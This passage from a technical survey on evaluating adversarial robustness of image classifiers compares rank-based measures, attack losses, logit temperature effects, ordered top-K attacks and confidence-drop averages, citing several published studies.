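$$\text{DCG}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2^{R_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

For the clean image, the first place contributes $2^{0.505}-1$, or 0.419. An FGSM attack swaps the two poodles, so the first place now contributes $2^{0.495}-1$, or 0.409, and the score is 0.409/0.419 = 0.977. A targeted CW attack turns the poodle into a snowmobile, which has relevance 0, so the score at first place is 0. Miniature poodle is now fourth and toy poodle eleventh, and they bring the cumulative score up when the sum reaches them:

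| Score down to place | Clean | FGSM | Targeted CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.977 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.260 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.433 |

In their main comparisons, Brama and colleagues use only the score at first place, because most applications depend on the top label. That score is a graded version of NLOR. It measures how strongly the clean image supported the new label and doesn't depend on where toy poodle ended up.

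The 0.01 cut-off makes the grading quite coarse. Standard poodle has a clean probability of only 0.001, so an attack that changed the label to standard poodle would have given a score of 0, the same as for snowmobile. If the network had been more than 99% sure of toy poodle, every other class would have had zero relevance, so every wrong label would have scored 0. For very confident networks, the score at first place therefore reduces to top-1 accuracy.

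The cut-off also makes the score depend on the scale of the logits. On the clean stop-sign photograph, all five classes have a probability above 0.01, and an image relabelled "speed limit" would score 0.21. Doubling the logits lowers the clean probability of "speed limit" from 0.05 to about 0.004, so the same mistake scores 0 even though the order of the classes hasn't changed.

The CW image also shows a general weakness of ranks. The network gave snowmobile a probability of only 0.005, and the next four classes had the same probability to three decimal places. 613 classes were above 0.001. No class clearly stood out, so the exact order near the top was close to arbitrary. A system that rejects predictions below some minimum confidence would have discarded this one.

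### Defence reciprocal rank

Brama and colleagues' second measure, defence reciprocal rank (DRR), combines the rank R of the correct class on the attacked image with its probability P:

$$\text{DRR}_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P+1}{R+1} & \text{if the class is in the top } k\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

After the FGSM attack, toy poodle ranks second with a probability of 0.428, so the score is 1.428/3 = 0.476. After the CW attack it ranks eleventh, so with k = 5 the score is 0.

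The class at rank R can have a probability of at most 1/R, because R − 1 other classes are at least as probable. The score at rank R therefore lies between 1/(R + 1) and 1/R. A correct prediction scores between 0.5 and 1, and a class ranked second scores between 0.33 and 0.5. Greater confidence can improve the score only within these ranges, so a wrong prediction can never score higher than a correct one.

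All the measures based on rank or clean score can be computed for the three attacked outputs:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of stop sign (interest class rank) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| OLNR | 2 | 5 | left out |
| NLOR | 2 | 5 | left out |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| NDCG variant at first place | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |
| DRR with k = 5 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

In both Output A and the FGSM poodle, the top two classes are swapped, but Output A has an NDCG score of 0.39 and the poodle has 0.977. The scores differ because the model gave "yield" much less support on the clean stop sign photograph than it gave "miniature poodle" on the clean poodle photograph. Their DRR scores are almost the same because DRR doesn't use the clean ranking.

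The value of 0.17 for B assumes that fifth place is inside the top five, as Brama and colleagues' text implies. Their formula requires the rank to be strictly less than k, which would make the value 0. The cut-off matters because the value drops by at least 0.167 when a class slips from fifth to sixth place, but may hardly change when it slips from fourth to fifth.

Output C is correct but scores only 0.68, because the model gives stop sign a probability of 0.36. Brama and colleagues intend this, since lower confidence may mean that a failed attack still had some effect. But DRR doesn't subtract the confidence the model had before the attack. The clean stop-sign photograph scores 0.90 and the clean toy poodle 0.81, so a score below 1 is not in itself evidence of an attack. The score also changes with the scale of the logits. Doubling the logits behind C would raise its DRR from 0.68 to 0.73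 without changing the ranking. To compare models fairly, one would need to report the clean DRR as well.

In their experiments, Brama and colleagues replace the softmax probability in DRR with a linear normalisation of the logits, and say that softmax gives similar results. They don't specify which classes the normalisation covers. If it covered all 1,000, each class would have a tiny share, and nearly every correct prediction would score just above 0.5.

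### What separated the attacks and defences

Brama and colleagues tested both measures on VGG19 with images from the ImageNet validation set. They used two targeted attacks, CW and L-BFGS (an early optimisation method), and three untargeted ones, FGSM, CW and the boundary attack. They excluded images that the network misclassified before the attack and attacks that failed, which left an average of 550 pairs of clean and attacked images per attack.

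Top-1 accuracy is then 100% on the clean images and 0% on the attacked ones, so it separates the two perfectly but can't distinguish one attack from another. Top-5 accuracy distinguishes the attacks, but it barely separates the weak ones from clean images, since the true class usually stays in the top five. The NDCG variant and DRR distinguished the attacks and also separated the weak ones from clean images. When Brama and colleagues examined the NDCG score at successive positions in the list, they found that untargeted attacks mainly lowered it at the first position, after which it levelled off at around 0.7. Targeted attacks lowered the scores across the whole top ten.

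The experiment doesn't show that the new measures' extra complexity is needed. Ordinary reciprocal rank would also be 1 on every clean image in this dataset and at most 0.5 on every attacked one, and it would vary with how far the true class fell. Besides their own measures, Brama and colleagues discuss results only for top-1 and top-5 accuracy. They also count it in the measures' favour that targeted attacks come out as stronger, as they had expected. But a targeted attack has to reach a particular class, which may be far down the clean ranking, so a low NDCG score partly reflects the choice of target.

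They then applied three kinds of defence to the attacked images. The first was adversarial training for 10 epochs. The second was bit-depth squeezing, which rounds each pixel to 4 or 5 bits to remove small changes. The third was dropout, which randomly switches off 10% or 30% of the units in one layer. Against the untargeted attacks, adversarial training and squeezing restored the correct label on more than half of the images, and dropout on about 20%. Against the targeted attacks, dropout restored fewer than 10%.

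Top-1 accuracy worked well for these comparisons, and both it and the new measures showed that dropout was the weakest defence. Top-5 accuracy was the least useful, because it gave all the conditions similar scores against untargeted attacks and didn't separate some of the defences from no defence. DRR was mainly useful because it was sometimes lower than the NDCG score, which Brama and colleagues attribute to defences that restore the correct label with reduced confidence. The attacks appear to have been made against the undefended network, so an adaptive attack could lower all the recovery rates. Brama and colleagues say the measures are for comparing known attacks and defences, not for estimating risk from unknown ones.

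### When the clean ranking is a poor reference

Some label changes are hardly mistakes. Brama and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph labeled "harvester" that also contains hay. Hay was the network's second choice on the clean image, and an attack moved it to first. Top-1 accuracy counts this as a failure, although the new label correctly names something in the picture. NLOR is 2, which indicates a mild change. The NDCG variant would also give partial credit if hay had a clean probability of at least 0.01. A measure based on the labels' meanings could easily rate the change as serious, because a harvester is a machine and hay is dried grass.

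Brama and colleagues use cases like this to argue against fixed word similarities. The background of a photograph, or a dog's posture, can make a label plausible for that image and no other. A poodle in front of flowers may lead the network to rank plants highly, though the words "poodle" and "plant" are not similar. But we can't tell from a high clean rank whether the class is in the picture or only resembles something in it. Hay was second in a picture that contains hay, and green mamba was second in a picture that contains only a similar snake, so both changes have an NLOR of 2.

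The clean ranking can also be wrong. Brama and colleagues assume that a well-trained model has learned how the classes relate to each other, so they treat its entire clean ranking as the ground truth. Their filter ensures that the top class is correct but doesn't check the order of the classes below it. Suppose a badly trained model ranks billboard second on every clean stop sign. An attack that turns a stop sign into a billboard then has an NLOR of 2, compared with 5 for the model in the running example, so the worse model gets a better score for the same mistake. Comparisons between attacks on one network avoid this problem because the reference ranking stays the same.

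Without the filter, even the NDCG variant's score at first place can mislead. Like FR@K, the variant gives a perfect score to a model that makes the same mistake before and after the attack. If the perturbation happens to correct the label, the score drops below 1. DRR avoids this as long as the evaluator tracks the true class and not the pre-attack label.

### Rank Graduation Robustness

Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR) sorts the test inputs by their score for one class and measures how stable that order is under a perturbation, whereas OLNR, NLOR and the other rank measures above sort the classes for one image. The Python library safeai computes RGR separately for each class and averages the results. A value close to 1 means that the order is stable.

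The two kinds of measure can produce opposite results. Suppose a model gives "stop sign" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three photographs of stop signs, and an attack reduces these to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The order of the photographs hasn't changed, so RGR shows no damage for this class, but the model now mislabels every photograph. Conversely, if the probabilities change from 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the order reverses while "stop sign" remains the top label on all three.

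RGR results also don't always come from adversarial attacks. The safeai library can run FGSM, PGD and several other attacks, but it uses random noise by default. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) mainly uses a "tail swap", which exchanges the lowest and highest values of each input feature between test cases. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) adds random noise to the model's predictions instead of its inputs, so the result does not depend on how the model responds to a changed input.

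## How the attack's objective determines the measured rank

The measured rank of the true class depends on both the model and the attack, and it depends heavily on the attack's objective, which is the quantity the attack raises or lowers as it searches for a perturbation. If an attack on a 1,000-class model leaves the true class in third place, it may be that no perturbation within the budget can push the class lower, or the attack may have stopped too early to find one. DeepFool, for example, usually swaps the first and second classes and then stops.

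### Top-k margin and worst-case retention

The top-k margin is the true class's score minus the k-th highest score among the other classes. If $z_y$ is the true class's logit and $z_{(k)}$ the k-th highest logit among the others, then

$$m_k(x) = z_y(x) - z_{(k)}(x)$$

Ties aside, the margin is positive exactly when the true class is in the top k. Worst-case retention at k is the share of images whose top-k margin stays positive under every perturbation within the budget ε:

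$$\text{worst-case retention at } k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} m_k(x_i+\delta) > 0\Big]$$

At k = 1 this is the robust accuracy that a perfect attacker would measure.

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margins for the stop-sign photograph follow from its probabilities:

| Output | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
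|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.08 | 2.77 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| A | −0.07 | 1.95 | 2.35 | 2.64 |
| B | −4.50 | −1.39 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.97 |

The margins grow from left to right because the k-th highest rival score never rises as k grows. Worst-case retention also cannot fall as k grows, because any perturbation that pushes the true class out of the top 5 also pushes it out of the top 4, 3, 2 and 1.

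Measured retention is only an upper bound on worst-case retention, and the bound can be very loose when the attack is aimed at the top label. In output A, yield already ranks above stop sign, so a search for the smallest successful change would end there, with a top-2 margin of 1.95. An evaluator who had only outputs A and C would report 100% retention at 2. In output B, however, a permitted perturbation makes the top-2 margin negative, so worst-case retention at 2 is 0%.

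### Three losses with the same success rate

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the objective by changing only the attack's loss. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition, which use the ImageNet classes. They used I-FGSM with 20 steps of 4/255 and a total budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget.

They compared three main losses. The CW loss is the highest rival logit minus the true class's logit. Cross-entropy is −ln p_y, as before. The third is their own relative cross-entropy, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all C classes from the cross-entropy of the true class. The softmax terms cancel, which leaves

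$$\text{RCE} = \text{CE}(x,y) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\text{CE}(x,j) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} z_j - z_y$$

Relative cross-entropy is the average logit minus the true class's logit. Zhang and colleagues found that a network's logits nearly always add up to almost zero, so raising this loss amounts to lowering the true class's logit.

The results, with three further attacks for comparison, were:

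| Loss | Top-1 success | Mean rank of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 100% | 391.40 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 752.90 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 100% | 1000.00 |
| Cross-entropy, towards the least likely class | 99.2% | 491.02 |
| Relative cross-entropy, towards the least likely class | 100% | 687.36 |
| FDA (disrupts internal features) | 100% | 619.90 |

The first three losses are indistinguishable by top-1 success, but their mean ranks differ by more than 600 places. With 1,000 classes, a mean of 1000.00 means the true class came last on practically every image. Worst-case retention for this network and budget is therefore 0% at almost every k. The true class ranks better under CW and cross-entropy because those attacks don't push it down as far as possible.

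The CW figure is less certain than the others. Zhang and colleagues report a mean rank of about 390 in three comparisons but 55.53 in a fourth, both far from last place, and do not explain the difference.

### Why the losses lead to different ranks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap with a three-class example in which the true class has a logit of 1 (probability 0.64), a near rival has 0.2 (0.29), and a far rival has −1.2 (0.07). Supposing that the attacker could change the logits directly, they work out the direction in which each loss rises fastest.

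The table below gives these directions and one for the top-2 margin. The last two columns show the Euclidean distance the logits must move in each direction before the true class loses first place and before it reaches last place.

| Objective | Direction (true, near, far) | Distance to lose first place | Distance to last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.57 | 3.11 |
| Cross-entropy | (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07) | 0.58 | 2.39 |
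| Relative cross-entropy | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.65 | 1.80 |
| Top-2 margin | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.13 | 1.56 |

CW raises only the near rival. This is the shortest route to a wrong label, but the far rival stays where it is, so the true class has to fall to −1.2 to reach last place. Cross-entropy raises each rival in proportion to its probability, so it raises the near rival about four times as much as the far one. The distance of 2.39 assumes a fixed direction. In practice it would be somewhat longer, because the direction turns towards CW's as the near rival gains probability. Relative cross-entropy raises both rivals equally, whatever the current logits.

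In this example, lowering the top-2 margin is the shortest way to put the true class last, but it is the slowest of the four objectives to change the top label. The best objective therefore depends on k, even with only three classes.

In this model, cross-entropy aimed at the least likely class never pushes the true class below the near rival. The attack raises the far rival and lowers the other two classes in proportion to their probabilities. The true class starts higher than the near rival and falls faster, but the difference in rate disappears as their probabilities converge. With 1,000 classes, we would expect such an attack to bring the true class down to the level of the other classes but not to the bottom. The measured mean rank of 491 is consistent with this, since a random order would give 500.5.

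A real attacker can change only pixels, and each pixel affects many logits at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a good direction for the logits should lead to a nearly good one for the pixels. They also report that relative cross-entropy can be slower in the first few steps, which fits its longer distance to a wrong label.

Their CIFAR-10 results show a similar trade-off. They made adversarial images on one network and tested them on four others. On a VGG19 network, cross-entropy changed the label on 98.4% of images and gave a mean rank of 5.24 out of 10. Relative cross-entropy changed the label on only 96.1% but gave a mean rank of 6.80. An evaluator who used only relative cross-entropy would therefore have slightly overestimated top-1 robustness.

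### How the scale of the logits changes the result

Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the order of the classes unchanged, but it can change the rank that a cross-entropy attack produces. Zhang and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature before computing the softmax in the attack's loss. At a low temperature, the attack concentrates on raising the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class, as CW does, while at a high temperature it spreads its effort evenly across the wrong classes, as relative cross-entropy does.

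| Temperature | 1/100 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank (rounded) | 77 | 347 | 394 | 492 | 753 | 947 | 988 | 1,000 |

A temperature of 1/8 has the same effect as multiplying the network's logits by eight. If two networks always ranked the classes identically but one had logits eight times as large, the same cross-entropy attack would give them mean ranks of about 753 and 347. The more confident network would look much more robust, but this would be an artefact of the attack, because any given perturbation would produce the same ranking in both networks.

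CW and relative cross-entropy avoid this problem because rescaling the logits multiplies the gradients of these losses by a constant, and I-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. Comparisons of rank between networks under cross-entropy should therefore adjust for logit scale or add a loss that does not depend on it.

Processing the image after the attack also changes the rank. When Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the adversarial images, the mean rank fell from 1,000 to 201 for relative cross-entropy, from 753 to 71 for cross-entropy and from 390 to 33 for CW. Changes in brightness and contrast had smaller effects. The three losses stayed in the same order in every case.

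### Transfer to other networks

Rank damage can also transfer to a network the attacker has never queried. Zhang and colleagues ran DenseNet-121, another standard image classifier, on the adversarial images made with ResNet-50. They then repeated the test with three common techniques for improving transfer: momentum, random changes to the input at each step, and smoothed gradients.

| Loss | Success, plain I-FGSM | Mean rank | Success, with the three techniques | Mean rank |
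|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 76.5% | 14.80 | 98.1% | 77.82 |
| Cross-entropy | 75.4% | 34.16 | 99.3% | 220.87 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 75.8% | 72.11 | 99.2% | 482.58 |

CW has a slightly higher top-1 success rate than the other plain attacks, but it pushes the true class down the least. The mean ranks over all images include those on which the attack failed, where the true class still ranks first. Among the images that fooled DenseNet-121, the mean ranks are about 19, 45 and 95.

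The order of the three losses by mean rank was the same on all five target networks, with and without the extra techniques. The effect was much weaker after transfer. Relative cross-entropy put the true class last on ResNet-50, but at an average rank of only 72 on DenseNet-121 and 13 on Inception-V3. A rank measured by transfer therefore depends on the source network as well as the loss. It also depends on the step size. In a separate test of I-FGSM settings, Zhang and colleagues found an average transferred rank of about 15 after 20 steps of 1/255, and about 40 with larger steps.

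They argue that the target class's rank is informative even when a targeted attack fails. Interpreting that rank requires comparing it with the class's rank before the attack. On Inception-V3, plain targeted attacks with three different losses all had 0% success and left the target class at mean ranks of 607, 582 and 560. A class placed at random would have an average rank of 500.5, so these ranks alone are no evidence that the attacks raised the target class.

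### When an attack stops at its goal

The CW loss above comes from the original Carlini-Wagner attack, but it gives very different ranks when the attacker also minimises the size of the perturbation. In 2020, Zhang and Wu, in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, ran the original attack on a ResNet-50 with randomly chosen target labels. For a target t, its penalty is

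$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{c \ne t} z_c - z_t\Big)$$

The penalty is zero as soon as the target class has the highest score. After that, the attack can improve its objective only by making the perturbation smaller, so pushing the true class further down the ranking does not help.

Zhang and Wu compared this attack with three untargeted ones, including MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum). They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine weightings of perturbation size against penalty, using either 30 or 1,000 steps for each.

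| Attack | Top-1 success | Retention at 5 | Retention at 10 | Retention at 100 | Reported mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 30 steps | 99.9% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 95.1% | 20.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 100% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 100% | 2.6 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 89.2% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 43.9% | 306.5 |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 99.9% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 32.3% | 404.4 |

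Giving the Carlini-Wagner attack more computation raised measured retention at 5 from 50.5% to 87.0%. The longer search found smaller perturbations, which left the true class closer to the top of the ranking. The attack became better at minimizing perturbation size but worse as a test of retention at 5.

The mean rank of 2.6 is too low to fit the other figures in its row if ranks start at 1. Zhang and Wu probably counted from 0, which would make it 3.6. Either way, it is about a hundredth of the 391 that Zhang and colleagues found with the CW loss on the same type of network. That CW-loss attack used 20 steps within a fixed budget and did not try to shrink the perturbation. "Attacked with CW" therefore doesn't describe an attack precisely enough for readers to interpret the rank.

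### Ordered top-K attacks

Zhang and Wu also proposed a far more demanding goal, the ordered top-K attack. The attacker chooses K wrong labels and their order, and succeeds only if the model ranks exactly those labels in that order in the first K places. For the stop-sign photograph with K = 2, output B is a success if the attacker chose "billboard, no entry" but a failure if the attacker chose "no entry, billboard", even though B ranks stop sign last.

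The true class is never among the chosen labels, so a successful attack puts it at rank K + 1 or lower. A failed attack does not show that the true class stayed in the top K, because the attack may have pushed it out but left the chosen labels in the wrong order. One minus the success rate is therefore an upper bound on worst-case retention at K for perturbations of the size the attack used.

Zhang and Wu tried two methods. One extends the Carlini-Wagner penalty to K labels. The other, adversarial distillation, constructs a probability distribution that ranks the chosen labels highest, in the right order, and changes the image until the model's output resembles it. With 1,000 steps per weighting, both reached 100% success at K = 5 on ResNet-50. At K = 10, adversarial distillation reached 98.4% and the extended penalty 64.5%, but both largely failed at K = 20 and above. With only 30 steps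 per weighting, both almost always failed at K = 10.

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) traces part of the difficulty to the losses. Suppose the attacker wants classes 2, 3 and 1 on top, in that order, and the model currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. These three are already in the right relative order, but the extended Carlini-Wagner penalty doesn't preserve it, so the next step may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.

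QuadAttacK uses the features that enter the network's last layer. The logits are a linear function of these features, so the required order becomes a set of linear inequalities. Quadratic programming finds the nearest features that satisfy them all, and the attack then changes the image to move its features towards that solution. With 60 steps, average success rates at K = 20 were 91.8% on DenseNet-121 and, on the vision transformers ViT-B and DEiT-S, 59.6% and 75.0%.

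A later method, RisingAttacK, applies the linear approximation to the whole network. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, compute how the relevant logits respond to each pixel. They then use a singular value decomposition to find a small set of pixel patterns that control the required order, and combine these patterns into a perturbation. They tested both methods with 60 steps on 1,000 images that all four networks classified correctly, using five random lists of target labels. The average success rates, with QuadAttacK first and RisingAttacK second, were:

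| K | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% / 95.6% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 99.8% / 57.1% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| 20 | 83.4% / 83.1% | 83.4% / 98.1% | 78.3% / 98.6% | 96.1% / 99.6% |
| 25 | 60.2% / 84.2% | 17.3% / 93.7% | 68.7% / 99.4% | 86.4% / 98.5% |
| 30 | 20.8% / 66.4% | 0% / 40.7% | 32.7% / 95.3% | 6.4% / 51.5% |

At K = 30, an evaluator using only QuadAttacK would have found no successful attack on DenseNet-121, while RisingAttacK succeeded in 40.7% of attempts on the same network. On ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeded in only 57.1% of attempts at K = 5 but 95.3% at K = 30, even though a true class outside the top 30 is also outside the top 5. QuadAttacK succeeded in 99.8% of attempts at K = 5, so RisingAttacK's lower rate reflects its search rather than the network's resistance.

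These averages also understate the damage, because an image fails worst-case retention if any perturbation works. At K = 30, RisingAttacK succeeded with at least one of the five lists on every image for ViT-B and on 87.7% of images for ResNet-50. Worst-case retention at 30 on ResNet-50 was therefore at most 12.3% for perturbations of that size. The attacks had no fixed budget, however. Paniagua and colleagues count RisingAttacK's perturbations as imperceptible when the largest pixel change averages below 8/255, which held up to K = 20 on ResNet-50 and DEiT-B, 15 on ViT-B and 10 on DenseNet-121.

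Success rates also vary with the experimental setup. At K = 20, QuadAttacK's success rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 91.8% in the original paper to 83.4% in the later test, while its rate on ViT-B rose from 59.6% to 78.3%. The two papers took their pretrained networks from different software libraries, started the search differently and sampled their images and targets separately. The choice of targets had a large effect in Zhang and Wu's shorter searches. At K = 5, adversarial distillation succeeded on 99.9% of images when the targets were the wrong classes with the highest clean scores, and on 68.6% when the targets were the wrong classes with the lowest clean scores. With the newer methods, Paniagua and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked classes were no harder to reach than random ones.

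### Matching the attack to the reported measure

To measure retention at 5, an evaluator should use an attack that lowers the top-5 margin. An ordered top-5 attack is more demanding than necessary, because the order of the five leading rivals doesn't matter. For the mean rank of the true class, relative cross-entropy is a better objective than CW or ordinary cross-entropy. Measuring top-1 robust accuracy still requires a top-1 attack, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest. Top-5 accuracy on images from a top-1 benchmark such as AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust top-5 accuracy, and may be a loose one.

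Relative cross-entropy isn't an exact substitute for rank either. Zhang and colleagues note that rank is an integer, so it has no useful gradient, and their loss does not maximise it directly. Because the loss averages over all rivals, it can also use part of the perturbation to raise the scores of classes that don't affect whether the true class stays in the top 5. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting success over a wide range of k.

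An evaluator can combine several attacks by recording, for each image, the lowest position the true class reached under any of them. If that position is 40th, the image counts as a failure at every k up to 39. The resulting retention curve is still an upper bound, but at every k it is at least as tight as the curve from any single attack.

Papers that report a rank should also state the loss, the budget, the number and size of the steps, and the stopping rule. PGD with cross-entropy gave a mean rank of 306.5 on ResNet-50 in Zhang and Wu's test, compared with 752.9 for I-FGSM with the same loss in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different images, so the number and size of the steps may explain only part of the gap.

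## Confidence drops, margins and confidence curves

Ranks leave out how much probability the true class loses. In output C, every class keeps the rank it had on the clean photograph, but the probability of stop sign falls from 0.80 to 0.36. Confidence drop measures this loss as the true class's probability on the clean image minus its probability on the attacked image:

$$\text{confidence drop} = p_y(x) - p_y(A(x))$$

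Some papers instead compare the highest probability before and after the attack, whichever class it belongs to. A third measure, the margin, is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, where scores can be probabilities or logits. This is the top-k margin at k = 1.

| | Clean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of stop sign | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
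| Confidence drop | – | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Drop in the highest probability | – | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Margin in probabilities | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.89 | 0.02 |
| Margin in logits | 2.08 | −0.07 | −4.50 | 0.06 |

Stop sign loses more probability in C, where it stays first, than in A, where it falls to second. In A, yield gains 0.35 of the 0.38 that stop sign loses and overtakes it. In C, four other classes share the loss, so none of them overtakes stop sign. Over many inputs, flipped labels and large losses still tend to occur together. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which studies the confidence that language models state along with their answers, found that large drops in confidence were more likely when the attack also changed the answer.

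The drop in the highest probability is negative for B because the model is more confident in "billboard" than it was in "stop sign", so the worst of the three outputs looks the least damaged.

A confidence drop can't exceed the clean confidence, so a model with low clean confidence can look stable. If a model gave "stop sign" a confidence of 0.30 on the clean photograph and 0.01 under attack, its drop would be 0.29. That is smaller than any drop in the table, although the attack removed nearly all of the model's confidence in the correct label.

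The margin's sign gives the top-1 result, and its size measures how far the output is from a different result. A and C have almost equal margins with opposite signs.

Like rank, confidence drops and logit margins depend on the attack's objective. Cross-entropy is suited to measuring confidence drops, and the CW loss to measuring logit margins. DeepFool usually doesn't find the worst value of either.

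### Averages over successful attacks

Three common averages cover only the m images on which the attack succeeded. The testing platform DEEPSEC, whose results Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, disputes, helped to popularise them. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the wrong label that the model gives to attacked image i, they are

$$\text{ACTC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{y_i}(A(x_i)), \qquad \text{ACAC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{\hat{y}_i}(A(x_i))$$

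$$\text{NTE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[p_{\hat{y}_i}(A(x_i)) - \max_{j \ne \hat{y}_i} p_j(A(x_i))\Big]$$

ACTC is the average confidence of the true class, and ACAC is the average confidence of the adversarial class, the wrong label that the model predicts. NTE, noise tolerance estimation, is the average lead of that wrong label over the runner-up. All three are averaged over successful attacks, which in the stop-sign example are A and B. ACTC is (0.42 + 0.01)/2 = 0.215, ACAC is (0.45 + 0.90)/2 = 0.675, and NTE is (0.03 + 0.86)/2 = 0.445. NTE is not the margin with its sign reversed, because the runner-up in B is "no entry", at 0.04, rather than the true class.

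Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, treat NTE as a property of the model and read a higher value as greater vulnerability. Their formula starts from the probability of the pre-attack label instead of the new one, which appears to be a mistake because it would make NTE negative for every successful attack. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, treat NTE as a property of the adversarial example that estimates how much noise the example can absorb before it loses its wrong label. However, NTE is a gap between probabilities, so it does not measure that noise in pixels.

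According to Yang and colleagues, a high-quality model should have a high ACTC and a low ACAC. This can fail for the same reason as with mean OLNR, because a defence also changes which images enter the averages. Suppose that a defence repels attack A and restores the clean output, but does nothing about B or C:

| | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | A, B | B |
| Attack success rate | 67% | 33% |
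| ACTC | 0.215 | 0.01 |
| ACAC | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| NTE | 0.445 | 0.86 |
| Mean probability of stop sign, all three attacks | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The model has improved on one attack and is unchanged on the other two, but ACTC, ACAC and NTE all get worse. ACTC can also improve when the model gets worse. If stop sign and yield swapped probabilities in C, the model would fail under all three attacks, but ACTC would rise from 0.215 to about 0.26.

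Averaging over all attacked images avoids the problem, as the last row shows. To compare two models on failures alone, an evaluator can use only the images on which the attack succeeds against both. In the example, this leaves only image B, where the ACTC is 0.01 for both models.

This selection affects published comparisons. Guo, Bao and colleagues conclude that standard adversarially trained models remain vulnerable because they assign high confidence to wrong classes and low confidence to true ones. When they attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ PGD, accuracy was 0.0% without a defence and 35.1% after PGD adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's averages therefore leave out about a third of the images, probably the easier ones. Yang and colleagues repeatedly retrain networks on the test cases they misclassified, so the images included in each average can change with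 every round.

ACTC and ACAC also have built-in limits. When an attack succeeds, the wrong label has at least as much probability as the true class, so ACTC can't exceed 0.5. An attack that stops at the decision boundary leaves the two probabilities nearly equal, so a high ACTC may reflect only where the attack stopped.

### How temperature changes the drop

Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing them by a temperature above 1 lowers a model's confidence, and dividing them by one below 1 raises it. Suppose a three-class model has logits (5, 2, 0) on a clean image and (3, 2.5, 0) on the attacked one, where the first logit is for the true class.

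| Temperature | Clean confidence | Attacked confidence | Confidence drop | Logit margin, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.6 → 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 3 → 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 15 → 2.5 |

All three rows describe the same predictions, and every class keeps its rank. The drop is largest near temperature 1 and shrinks as the temperature rises or falls. At very high temperatures, every class has a probability close to 1/3 before and after the attack. At very low temperatures, the top class has nearly all the probability, so the drop approaches 0 if the predicted label stays the same and 1 if it changes. For an extremely overconfident model, the confidence drop therefore gives almost no information beyond top-1 accuracy.

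Rescaling can reverse the order of two attacks. Multiplying all the logits in the stop-sign example by four raises the drop from 0.38 to 0.57 for A but only from 0.44 to 0.45 for C, so A now looks more damaging than C.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of rescaling on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. In one experiment, they trained the language model DeBERTa to sort film reviews, then changed only the temperature, so clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%. They attacked each version with PWWS, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

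| Version | Mean top-class confidence, clean | Same, under PWWS | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 86.04% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 99.95% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Underconfident | 50.00007% | 50.00004% | 25.17% | 32.18% |

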